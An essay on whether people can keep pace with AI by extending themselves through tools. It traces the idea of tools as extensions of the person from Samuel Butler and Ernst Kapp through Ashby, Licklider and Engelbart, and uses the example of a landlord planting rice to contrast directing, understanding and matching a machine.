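# Can people keep pace with their technology by augmenting themselves? The view of tools as extensions of the person

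## What it means to extend a person, and to keep pace

On the extension view, tools enlarge human capacities and are best understood as added parts of the person, like prostheses. A hammer adds to the arm, a telescope to the eye and a notebook to the memory. Writers have held versions of this view since the nineteenth century. Its practical counterpart is augmentation, which means using outside tools, implants, drugs or genes to raise what a person can do beyond the usual human range. Some people conclude from the two together that as artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable, people can keep pace by continuing to extend themselves. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "extend" and "keep pace" mean.

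*Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) describes a landlord who needs to know how many pounds of rice to plant in his paddy fields, cannot do the sum, and hires an expert. Suppose another landlord uses machines instead. With a calculator, she still measures the fields, finds out how much seed an acre takes and decides which numbers to multiply; the machine does only the multiplication. With an AI adviser, she describes the fields, gets a figure with reasons for it, and accepts or changes the figure. With an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks by itself, she types one sentence asking it to get the fields planted. The agent works out the quantity, orders the seed, hires the planters and sends her a note when they have finished. The rice gets planted in all three cases. In which of them has the landlord's own capacity grown?

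Writers on the subject disagree even about what a calculator does for its user. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, describe the common view that it is a mere tool, which produces the right answer without improving the user's mathematical ability because it does the mathematics in her place. They reserve "enhancement" for changes in how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class of things that improve decisions and mental performance. Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who writes a thing down and reads it later has remembered it by using other skills, writing and reading, rather than by strengthening her memory. A calculator likewise seems to amplify arithmetic only if one looks at the answer and ignores how the user got it. Brey instead attributes the calculation to the user and the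 machine as a unit, since the user relies on the machine but somebody has to know which operations to enter and in what order.

The agent looks more like a contractor. In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguished handing a task over completely, learning the machine's method until one no longer needs the machine, and extension proper, where person and tool work so closely together that the benefit disappears when the tool does. In their example, someone who gives a whole novel to a translation program and takes back the result has outsourced the job, while someone who studies the output and picks up better turns of phrase has learned from it. Only someone who knows a little of both languages, divides the sentences with the program and corrects its nonsense has an extension. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect that person and the program to translate much better together than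 either could alone. By their standard the agent does not extend the landlord, because she has given the task away. Brey would presumably say that it does, since he counts even the hired expert as an extension of the landlord's mental abilities.

The adviser could fall on either side, depending on who does which step. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) calls this the "execution locus", and notes that two people can each use AI ten times while one delegates polishing sentences and the other delegates the core of an argument. Likewise, a landlord who checks the adviser's reasons against last year's harvest does much more thinking than one who reads only the figure, even though both use the same software.

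A tool's measured effect also depends on when performance is measured. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, 1991) separates changes in performance that occur only while a person works with a tool from more general, longer-lasting changes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the assisted result from the state in which the person goes on to the next task. It also cautions that doing worse after losing a useful tool does not by itself show that the tool damaged anyone's skill. The landlord would be slower without her calculator even if her arithmetic were as good as ever.

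### Four claims

Arguments for extending people often run together four claims that need separate support:

- Tools enlarge what people can do.
- Tools are part of the person who uses them.
- People who extend themselves will keep up with the tools of the future.
- People ought to extend themselves.

The easiest of these claims to accept is that tools enlarge what people can do. Brey's version, which he calls the extension thesis, is that all artifacts add to the bodily and mental means by which people carry out their intentions. Someone who cannot climb a tree cannot reach an apple ten feet up, but with a ladder or a long stick she can. A tool does not have to resemble an organ to add to people's means. Electric lamps do so by giving light, though no human faculty produces even weak light.

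Calling a tool part of the person goes further than calling it useful. Brey gives the example of a blind man who has learned to use a cane. He no longer attends to the cane but perceives the world through it, and he experiences it as part of his body. He doesn't experience the roof over his head that way, though it is useful too. Philosophers have made a stronger claim about thinking. According to the extended mind thesis, a notebook or a program can literally be part of someone's mind if it plays the right role. Authors also differ about what tools extend. *Taking stock of extension theory of technology* lists four influential answers: the organism, the lived body and the senses, people's intentions and desires, and their faculties and capabilities. A person could accept that tools extend her intentions without thinking that any tool is part of her body or mind.

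The claim that people can keep up is a prediction about how fast their abilities will grow compared with their technology's. A woman on a ladder can reach higher than she could from the ground, but still not as high as a crane. Counting the AI as part of the person would make every improvement in the AI an improvement in her, but she would then keep up only by definition. The landlord would be keeping up with her agent even if she didn't know what it was doing and couldn't stop it, which is probably not what anyone hoped for.

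Whether people ought to extend themselves depends on values as well as forecasts. Erler and Müller report that the entrepreneur Elon Musk wants to develop brain implants that would enhance human thinking, because he believes continued progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. On this argument, merging is necessary for keeping up, but it might not be enough, and someone could accept the whole argument and still find the harms too great. Erler and Müller discuss several possible harms, including employers requiring staff to wear devices that monitor their attention, and a growing gap between people who can afford augmentation and people who cannot. A person may also want a better memory for its own sake, rather than to compete with machines. And someone can believe that technology extends people and still worry about the effects,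 as the media theorist Marshall McLuhan did. According to Brey, he held that electric technology had extended the human nervous system itself, but also warned that by relying too much on such extensions people were becoming "servomechanisms" to them.

### Understanding, directing and matching

Users of earlier tools did most of the thinking themselves, so anyone who could work a tool was unlikely to fall behind it. AI may do that thinking for its users. Hutchins observed that computers differ from other mental aids because they may also mimic parts of human thought, and AI agents now also take over planning and choosing, on longer and longer tasks.

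"Keeping pace" with a technology can mean being able to understand how it works and why it produces the results it does. It can also mean being able to direct it, which includes deciding what it does and changing or stopping it. Or it can mean matching it by doing the same work equally well. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

Directing a technology, understanding it and matching its performance are separate abilities. Most drivers direct a car without understanding its mechanics. Hernández-Orallo and Vold make this comparison, and note that a person need only master the buttons to use a calculator. Brey's first landlord can tell his expert which fields to include and can decline to follow the advice, though he could not have done the sum himself. A schoolchild who has learned long multiplication understands a method for finding the calculator's answers but will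 never match its speed. An aircraft engineer in a passenger seat may understand the plane better than anyone else on board, but she does not direct it. A human translator may match a translation program on a given page without knowing how it works or having any say in what it does for its other users.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, work out in some detail how a person can direct a machine without matching it. They take one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed computer to work on, and give it one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. They then vary only the role of the user:

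- As an operator, the user plans the work and finds the reports and datasets, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand.
- As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent has drafted, divides the work with it, and can take over its part at any moment.
- As a consultant, she gives feedback while the agent plans and works for long stretches. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may have no means of taking control or editing its output directly.

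The agent has even more autonomy in the two remaining roles, approver and observer. Since the agent's abilities are the same in every role, Feng and colleagues conclude that its autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before every action.

It is harder to say how much people can direct what they don't understand. A landlord who has to approve each seed order, but cannot tell a sensible order from a foolish one, has the final say but little basis for deciding. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect this difficulty to grow as AI becomes more powerful, because people may be unable to absorb many of the concepts it produces, even with great progress in explaining how it works. This matters for empowerment, meaning how far people's own choices determine what happens to them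 and their society, because empowerment seems to depend more directly on directing machines than on matching them.

Matching is also ambiguous unless we specify who does the matching. A landlord with an AI agent may do as well as a neighbour who has the same agent. She may even do as well as the agent itself, simply because it does her work. That doesn't show whether she and the agent together do better than the agent would alone.

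### Tools, implants and changes to the body

Tools outside the body are the most familiar means of augmentation. Levinson (2023) counts hammers, knives, horses and jet planes as "bodily prostheses", and treats the abacus and the computer as devices that amplify the mind. A person can put such a tool down, lend it or replace it with a better one.

Implants go inside the body. The most relevant kind here is the implanted brain-computer interface, which links the brain directly to a computer by reading brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. Erler and Müller cite studies in which people with paralysis used such interfaces to control tablet computers by thought. Other brain-computer interfaces are outside tools, such as a headband that picks up electrical activity through the scalp. The headband gets a coarser signal than electrodes in the brain, but it avoids the surgical risks of bleeding,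 infection and brain damage.

Biological change alters how the body itself works, for instance through drugs or genes. Vaccination is an everyday example. Erler and Müller class the COVID-19 vaccines as enhancements as well as medicine, because immunity to that virus is not part of the normal human condition. Hernández-Orallo and Vold do not count a drug that sharpens thinking as an extension, because all the thinking still happens in the brain. So a person can be augmented without being extended in their sense.

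The location of a device does not determine who does the thinking. If an implant delivered the AI adviser's figure straight to the landlord's brain, she would not have to read it on a screen, but she would have done no more of the reasoning than before.

### Complements and substitutes

A machine complements people if it makes their contribution worth more, and substitutes for them if it makes that contribution unnecessary. A spreadsheet complements an accountant who knows which costs to question, because she can now test her suspicions in minutes, but it substitutes for the clerk who used to add up the columns. The same machine can also complement a person in one part of their job and substitute for them in another.

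Other authors draw similar distinctions in similar words. Brey's is about organs rather than jobs. A car replaces the legs as a means of transport, clothing supplements the skin, and a telescope enhances the eye by working together with it. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, asks in Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* what remains when the tool is gone. He calls the abacus "complementary" because expert users develop a mental abacus and can set the real one aside. He calls the calculator and satellite navigation "competitive" because people without them are no better off than when they started. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thinks tools are more likely to fall along a spectrum than into two categories. He also thinks Krakauer has missed a kind of tool. Danaher reasons much better with a pen and notepad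 and has not learned to do without them, yet they do not replace his thinking. *Doom Researching* (2026) comes closer to this. It defines augmentation as extending what a researcher can do while preserving or building her own capacity, and substitution as leaving that capacity unused.

These distinctions do not match the economic one. A calculator is competitive in Krakauer's sense, because its user learns no arithmetic from it, but it may still complement an engineer by making her ideas easier to test. Krakauer's test also fits poorly with Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of extension, which requires the benefit to disappear when the tool is taken away. Krakauer objects to the calculator for that very reason, and the mental abacus he admires would not count as an extension under their definition.

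A machine can also change from a complement to a substitute while the person stays the same. Suppose the landlord knows which of her fields drain badly. An adviser that needs this information from her makes her knowledge more useful, because it can turn that knowledge into a good planting plan. If a later agent can measure the drainage itself, she will know as much as she ever did, but the planting will no longer depend on what she knows.

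## Tools as added limbs and organs, 1863 to 1930

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would one day replace people as the ruling species, and in 1865 that machines were only extra limbs people had added to their bodies. Both pieces appeared in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. While living in New Zealand, Butler had read and admired Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin explained how species change by natural selection, in which individuals with useful variations tend to survive and pass those variations on. Butler applied the same reasoning to steam engines.

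### Rivals or limbs

The earlier piece, Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, is a letter to the editor over the signature "Cellarius". Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines have developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals or plants develop.
2. Machines descend from one another with changes, as species do. The watch, for instance, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Usefulness to people decides which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals.
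3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power will do for machines what intellect did for humanity.
4. Machines still need people in order to reproduce, but people would gladly end that need, and machines already help to make other machines.
5. Meanwhile more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Given enough time, machines will be supreme, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

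Butler's letter-writer expects the machines to be kind masters, since they will need people to feed and repair them, but he still wants every machine destroyed at once. If readers object that they could no longer live without machines, he says, that proves their servitude has begun.

The second step fits badly with the conclusion, because if machines survive by being useful to people, we would expect them to become ever better servants. Butler returned to this problem later.

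His second article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, has a Latin title that means something like "drunken late-night musings", and its narrator claims to be writing over hot whisky. (Butler told a friend that he had really written it on tea.) According to the editor of Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he wrote it after his return to England and sent it out to New Zealand. The article corrects "a previous correspondent" of the paper, who was Butler himself. It argues as follows:

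1. No other animal designed its own limbs. Chance and hard conditions shaped them over millions of years.
2. The ape that first carried a stick did something new, because it added a limb by forethought. The stick helped its descendants to walk upright, and then served them as a club and a lever.
3. As people handled more things they understood more, so their minds grew along with their bodies. The bee is short of hands and has never thought of adding any, and so she lives much as her ancestors did.
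4. People hand their added limbs down to their children, who therefore start life with different powers from their ancestors. Humanity keeps changing in this way while other species almost stand still.

On this account, machines are part of the human body rather than a separate kingdom of life. A human being is a "machinate mammal", a mammal whose body includes its machinery, and every invention adds a limb or organ. The watch, described in 1863 as a little creature that might drive clocks to extinction, is treated in 1865 as an organ that matters more to its owner than his whiskers.

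Butler had little evidence for this. He thought that a race of people without tools would prove his point, but admitted that none existed. Instead, he relied on unsupported claims, such as that Chinese civilisation had become as fixed as that of the ants because it had stopped inventing new limbs.

The two articles hardly differ about the facts. In both, machinery changes quickly and the human body changes slowly. They differ over whether a change in machinery counts as a change in people, and it isn't obvious what observation could settle that. Butler seems to have remained undecided. In a preface to *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872, he recalled rewriting and enlarging the first article for another paper in 1865, the same year the second article contradicted it.

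### The case for destroying machines

The novel gives both arguments to philosophers in an imaginary country. Its narrator, a young sheep farmer, crosses a mountain range and finds a people who are horrified by his pocket watch, because their ancestors destroyed most of their machinery. He then translates the treatise that persuaded those ancestors to do it. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, divides the treatise into eight lines of argument and treats the reply as a ninth. He also warns that nobody knows how seriously Butler meant any of it.

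Several of the arguments in *The Book of the Machines* concern consciousness. The treatise argues that the earth was once a hot ball with no conscious thing on it, yet consciousness arose, so its near absence from present machines does not guarantee that future machines will lack it. The writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. He assumes that conscious life has existed for some twenty million years and asks readers to compare that with how far machines have advanced in the last thousand.

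The attacker also considers whether people might speed up. Perhaps children will one day learn the differential calculus from their mothers and nurses, as they now learn to speak. He thinks this improbable, and expects no gain in human intellect or strength that would offset the progress of the machines. In this 1872 text, he thus denies that people will keep pace in the sense of matching their machines. He is nearly as doubtful that people will keep directing them. Some people hope that humanity's moral influence will be enough to rule the machines, but he would not rely on a machine's moral sense.

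In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he turns to dependence. The attacker thinks that if people lost all their tools, clothing, machine-made food and knowledge of mechanics at once, they would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few survivors who would soon be worse off than monkeys. He has already noted that the human body is home to swarms of parasites, and asked whether people might themselves become parasites on machines, each an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Atmore reads this as a story about a partnership that goes wrong. People and machines need each other at first, but the machines grow more autonomous and people more dependent, until people survive only because the machines tolerate them.

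Butler then addresses the weakness in his 1863 letter. An objector says the machine will always be the servant, because people scrap any machine that fails to serve them. The attacker answers that a servant can become a master by small economic steps. People who use the best machines prosper, while those who neglect machines or use inferior ones fall behind their competitors and may even die. Each person therefore has a reason to improve machinery, whatever that does to people in general. The attacker talks as if the machines had planned this, but his argument is probably the best in the treatise because it works even if machines want nothing.

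The attacker adds that some machines no longer get their energy through people. A spade is powered by the food its digger eats, so it stops when he is too hungry to dig, whereas a steam engine burns its own coal. A person still drives the engine, but the attacker doubts that the driver has much chance to direct it as he would choose. The driver can stop the train at any time. In practice he stops it only at the places other people have fixed, or when something blocks the line, because his food and warmth depend on obeying his employers.

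The attacker admits that giving up machinery would cause hardship. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so losing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. He still asks for the destruction of everything invented in the past three hundred years. The country settles on 271 years, after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle that the washerwomen like, and civil wars follow.

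### The reply, and who has the most limbs

The concluding chapter of *The Machines* describes the only serious attempt to answer him. In it, a defender of machines repeats the article of 1865, sometimes word for word. He says that other animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, while many of ours lie detached in different parts of the world. A person digging with a spade has a longer forearm, in which the shaft is an extra bone, the iron plate is a new kind of hand, and the original hand is a joint. He counts an umbrella as an organ for wet weather and says that people carry their memories in their pocketbooks. He also applies the comparison in reverse, describing a natural leg as a better wooden leg than anyone knows how to make.

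It follows that people who can afford more equipment have more limbs. Butler had already drawn this conclusion in *Lucubratio Ebria*, where he said that the important varieties of humanity were now the rich and the poor, who differed more in physical organisation than any two races. He said a rich man could travel from New Zealand to England whenever he liked because he could attach part of a steamship to himself. Butler proposed to measure people by horsepower, and called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He was careful to describe the man of a thousand horsepower as more highly organised than his neighbour rather than better. In *Erewhon* the defender drops most of this caution, saying that only millionaires have the full set of limbs and that the poor respect them as a dog respects its master.

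This is satire, but the point about ownership is fair, and it recurs in present-day worries about unequal access to AI. In the 1865 article, Butler calls the railway train a giant's foot that five hundred people may own at once, and in the novel he adds that they must have the money for the fare. The passengers therefore hire the foot rather than own it, and the railway company decides where it goes. Both texts also list a coachman among the organs of a well-developed man, alongside his carriage and two horses. Calling the coachman somebody else's limb shows who gives the orders but leaves out what he thinks of them, though he presumably has plans of his own. Brey's account leaves out the views of the landlord's hired expert in much the same way.

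The defender has one serious and ugly fear, that machines will even out people's strength and so weaken competition, which would let people of "inferior physique" survive and have children. He then imagines the whole body becoming a useless remnant, until a man is only a soul and some machinery.

### Does the reply answer the worry about dependence?

The reply answers part of the attack. A man without lungs would die within minutes, much sooner than in six weeks, but nobody concludes that his lungs have enslaved him. If ploughs and looms belong to people in anything like the way lungs do, needing them is no disgrace either. The attacker partly concedes this when he compares civilisation's need for machines with the body's need for air, and when he says that people cannot study the planets unless they make the telescope part of themselves. The defender can therefore fairly say that dependence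 alone doesn't make a tool a master. As Atmore observes, both the attack and the reply depend on how hard it is to say where the person ends and the machine begins.

Besides worrying about dependence, the attacker asked who really decides what the machines do. The defender doesn't answer that question with examples like the spade, because a spade's holder plainly decides where it digs. The attacker's examples include a stoker who feeds coal to an engine all day. The stoker doesn't own the engine, can't take it where he likes, and will probably lose his job if he stops feeding it. It would be absurd to call the engine one of his limbs. If anything, he and the engine are both limbs of the railway company. The defender's reply makes the stoker's dependence sound better without changing it.

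A company that neglects its machinery will lose business to its rivals whether or not we call the machinery its limbs. If machines count as "the mode of development" of the human body, the defender can say that people are advancing as fast as their inventions, but young children will know no more calculus than they did before. His fear that the body will wither also concedes a good deal of the attacker's case, because it assumes that people will become wholly dependent on their extensions. This may be why Butler has the defender lose the debate.

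Butler's defender has no test for when a tool counts as part of a person. A pocketbook, a steamship and a coachman all count because they are at somebody's disposal. Modern philosophers have tried to say more exactly when a tool qualifies.

### From Kapp to Freud

Ernst Kapp tried to turn the comparison between tools and limbs, which Butler had used mainly to tease, into a theory of where tools come from. Kirkwood and Weatherby's *Operations of Culture* (2018) describes Kapp as a German émigré who read the philosopher Hegel in rural Texas and wrote what is arguably the first philosophy of technology. His book, *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology"), appeared in 1877. Its central idea, organ projection, is that people unconsciously transfer the form, function and proportions of their bodies to the things they make.

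As Brey reconstructs Kapp's reasoning, someone wants to do what an organ does, but with more power. The organ is the standard for the new tool, so the tool's right form can only come from the organ. A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of a hand becomes a bowl, and an arm with its hand becomes a rake, an oar or a shovel. The English *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018) reproduces one of Kapp's illustrations, of an American axe beside a human arm. The likeness is presumably close to the one Butler saw in the spade, with a handle that lengthens the arm and a metal head that takes over the work of the hand.

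Kapp extended the idea to instruments and networks. He held that the lens in an optical instrument imitates the lens of the eye, that railways imitate the blood vessels, and that telegraph cables imitate the nerves. Urbanomic's *TH12. Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit* quotes him as calling the comparison between the telegraph and the nervous system "self-evident", and adds that such views were already common by the 1870s. On Kapp's theory, makers need not intend these likenesses and often notice them only afterwards, if at all.

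That delay matters to him because he thought that people learn what they are from what they have made. Someone who has ground a glass lens, for example, can use it to understand what the lens in an eye is for. Butler's defender is interested in what people can do with their added limbs, while Kapp is also interested in what they can learn from them. Grigenti (2016), in *Ernst Kapp*, even says that for Kapp people can become self-aware only through technology. Scholz, in *Der Weltgeist in Texas*, complains that most readers overlook what Kapp said about knowledge because they know him through later theories of tools as prostheses. Kapp started from a discussion at the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s, where one speaker said that human beings have to invent their way of life and so create themselves, even their own bodies.

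Organ projection works best for simple hand tools. A rake has to fit a hand and do a job that hands already do, so it looks rather like one. The theory also suggests why engineers and anatomists so often borrow one another's comparisons. But Kapp claimed much more. In a chapter on the state in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik*, he declared that artefacts were "without exception" copies of parts of the organism. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Brey gives several: fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes. He concedes that one can compare a net to webbed fingers, but anything resembles anything else in some respect, and it is hard to believe that fingers inspired the net.

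The wheel is an awkward case for Kapp too. It does some of the work of legs, yet no part of the human body spins freely on an axle. When McLuhan later described the wheel as an extension of "feet in rotation", he was comparing what wheels and feet do, without claiming that they look alike. The saw is awkward for a different reason. It needs an arm to move it, but as Brey points out, an arm can't saw by itself, so the saw adds a power instead of enlarging one the arm already had.

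Kapp could answer that the copying is unconscious, so the inventors of the wheel and the net need not have known what they were imitating. But if a likeness counts as evidence for projection, and the lack of an obvious likeness only means that the projection lies deeper, it is hard to imagine a tool that would count against the theory. Brey's extension thesis doesn't require tools to resemble parts of the body, which seems the right choice.

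Kapp also thought that some technology was bad for people, which brings him close to Butler's attacker. Brey reports Kapp's view that technology serves individuals and communities only when it projects from human faculties. When people develop it merely to fit into a larger technical system with some higher purpose, it ends up limiting their freedom, security and culture. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that every artefact is a projection, but it is more relevant to the engine driver and the stoker than anything Butler's defender says.

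Kirkwood and Weatherby find traces of Kapp in McLuhan and also in Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud described the modern human being as a kind of "prosthetic God" whose added organs give him great power but fit him badly and have not made him happy. Butler's defender had ranked people by the number of limbs they could command, with millionaires at the top. Freud's complaint applies to the millionaires too, since they could command the most limbs and still be no happier than people with fewer.

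## Computers as aids to thought, 1956 to 1993

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed amplifying human intelligence as the steam engine had amplified muscle power. Ashby was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He believed that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding", and he didn't expect cleverer leaders to help much. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, noted that tests find few adults with an intelligence quotient (IQ) above 150 and none above 200. He compared waiting for a genius to the Romans hoping to breed stronger slaves when they needed James Watt's engine. A modern workman, he reasoned, commands a thousand horsepower, although his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would raise an ordinary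 IQ of 100 to a million.

The figure of a million is rhetorical, since IQ tests compare people with one another and have no scale that runs that high. But Ashby had a fairly exact idea of what his machine would amplify. He started from the claim that correct answers are easy to produce. A child doodling at random will sooner or later write down a true equation. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out one particular equation of thirteen symbols, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child isn't a mathematician, because he is just as willing to write down false equations. As he learns mathematics, he becomes more selective and writes fewer false ones. In Ashby's view, solving a problem means selecting the right option from a set, and a genius is someone who selects unusually well.

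Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one option from eight takes three bits, because three halvings leave a single option, and choosing one from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. Ashby imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He picks Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit choice determined his secretary's 15.6-bit selection, so some amplification has occurred.

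His textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, has a more mechanical example. A water bath kept at a steady temperature needs correcting up or down a hundred times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer has multiplied his effort about 36 times by the end of the year. After ten years the ratio would be 365, though the designer would not have become ten times cleverer. The ratio compares what the machine does with what its designer put in, so it can keep growing without further work from the designer.

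### Where the extra selection comes from

Critics had already objected that such a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can never do more than he can. Ashby replied that medieval engineers must have said something similar about power. No system of levers gives out more work than a man puts in, yet one stoker can now keep every wheel in a factory turning. He first lifts the coal into the furnace with his own strength, and the burning coal then supplies far more energy than he did. A designer can likewise use a little selection to set up a process that does most of the selecting. For example, a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates out the stones, and the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the rest of the staff.

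In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby wrote that amplifiers mostly work by "supplementation", drawing on some other, more plentiful source. His example is a boy whose father does all his weightlifting for him. The designer of a crane has to remember where the power comes from, but the person using it may as well forget, because he needs the ship loaded.

Both points of view are reasonable, but they give different answers about keeping pace. The boy can get weights lifted without growing stronger, but only as long as his father agrees. Ashby's personnel manager and his secretary are amplifiers in the same sense, and both could resign. Ashby's stoker turns all the wheels in the factory, but he presumably has no more say over what it makes than Samuel Butler's stoker had over where his engine went.

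Ashby hoped to apply his method to whole societies. Users would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family living on less than £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would keep disturbing it until it settled into a state that met them. He had built a small device, the Homeostat, on this principle. When its four needles moved away from the centre, it tried combinations from a table of random numbers, about 300,000 in all, until the needles came back. Ashby could fairly claim that the device found solutions he had not foreseen.

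People can direct such a machine without matching its abilities, but only through the conditions they list. A government could meet all three of Ashby's conditions by conscripting the unemployed at £500 a year and imposing a curfew. The machine would stop searching once it found this solution, because nothing on the list rules it out.

Ashby himself worried that searching for an answer would take too long. Suppose an answer has a thousand parts and each part can take any of a hundred values. A machine that had to test every combination would never finish, even at a million tests per microsecond. If it could settle each part separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, and at one a second it would finish in a little over a day. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether real problems can be divided this way. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often could be, at least for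 limited periods, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. He also noted that a searcher can save time by using past experience to rule out many options, and often by working on a model instead of the thing itself, as the astronomers Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper.

### Thinking, and getting ready to think

Ashby's users say what they want and wait for it, whereas the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to work with a computer while they were still finding out what they wanted. Computers in his day needed a fully stated problem. He gave the example of a commander trying to direct a battle, who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, when the battle is already over, receives a sheet of paper twenty feet long, full of numbers that suggest something else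 to try.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes an informal study that Licklider made of his own technical work to find out what computers could usefully take over. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he thought of as working time. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

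Licklider was both the investigator and the only subject of the study, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. He joked that his main activity turned out to be keeping records. He also decided which activities counted as preparation. Someone who plots a graph by hand may learn about the data while plotting, and his records are not enough to determine how much his few seconds of insight depended on the hours of preparation before them.

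Even if we take the figure at face value, it sets a limit as well as a target. If a computer had done all of Licklider's preparation instantly and he had spent the freed time thinking, he would have done between six and seven times as much thinking (1 divided by 0.15). That would have been a large improvement, but a faster computer could not have added to it, because he would already have been spending all his time thinking.

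Licklider proposed dividing the work between people and computers according to what each did well. He described people as flexible but "noisy, narrow-band devices", and computers as fast, accurate and single-minded. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely events, which together happen too often to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work that fills the time between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

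Licklider called this arrangement symbiosis, after partnerships such as the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He distinguished symbiosis from the view of machines as extensions of the person. The engineer J. D. North had written about "mechanically extended man", and Licklider agreed that older machines merely extended the arm and then the eye, helping a person who supplied all the initiative. He thought this was no longer true of some large computer systems, whose operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested that North might call these "humanly extended machines". In his view they weren't symbiotic either, because their designers had set out to do without people.

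Licklider didn't expect even a good partnership between people and computers to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", he wrote, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before that, there would be a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. A group advising on the Air Force's research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That would leave five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads him as saying that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough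 to be worth planning for.

Licklider partly saw a weak point in the division of labour. He wrote that people give a computer a course of action, but give another person a goal and let them choose how to reach it. He wanted computers to accept goals too, because people find it easier to think that way, and he expected that programs would eventually devise their own procedures for reaching them. But a machine that does this has taken over part of the thinking he had assigned to the person. In the example of the landlord and her paddy fields, this is what distinguishes the agent from the calculator.

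### The pencil and the brick

Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, began with the person rather than the computer. People in a modern society, he argued, already owe most of their effectiveness to things they weren't born with. Someone from a culture without cars may have the same eyes, hands and brain as a city driver, but she can't drive through traffic until she has learned how, in small steps that build on one another. Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, sorted the things that make the difference into four kinds:

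- artefacts, which are physical objects for handling either materials or symbols;
- language, which includes the concepts people use to divide up the world as well as the words for them;
- methodology, meaning the procedures and strategies people use to organise their work;
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three up to the point where they are useful.

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole "H-LAM/T system", short for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained", since a better machine by itself might achieve little. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line it had already typed. At first it would only save the writer some retyping, but she might soon start putting down thoughts in any order and rearranging them later. She could then handle more complicated arguments, and might begin to keep files that would have been too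 much trouble before. A small change in a tool could therefore change many of her methods, including how she planned her work.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he did not think anyone could make people more intelligent. He accepted it once he decided that the greater intelligence belonged to the trained person together with her tools, language and methods. Her native ability stays the same, but she can do more with them than without them. This is close to Brey's view of the calculator, in which the user and the machine do the sum as a unit. Engelbart still gave the person a special place in the unit. When the system solves a hard problem, he wrote, the key decision comes from the state of the person's own mind, and the purpose of all the earlier activity is to get her mind into that state. Ashby's machine could produce a solution that nobody understood,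 which would not have served that purpose.

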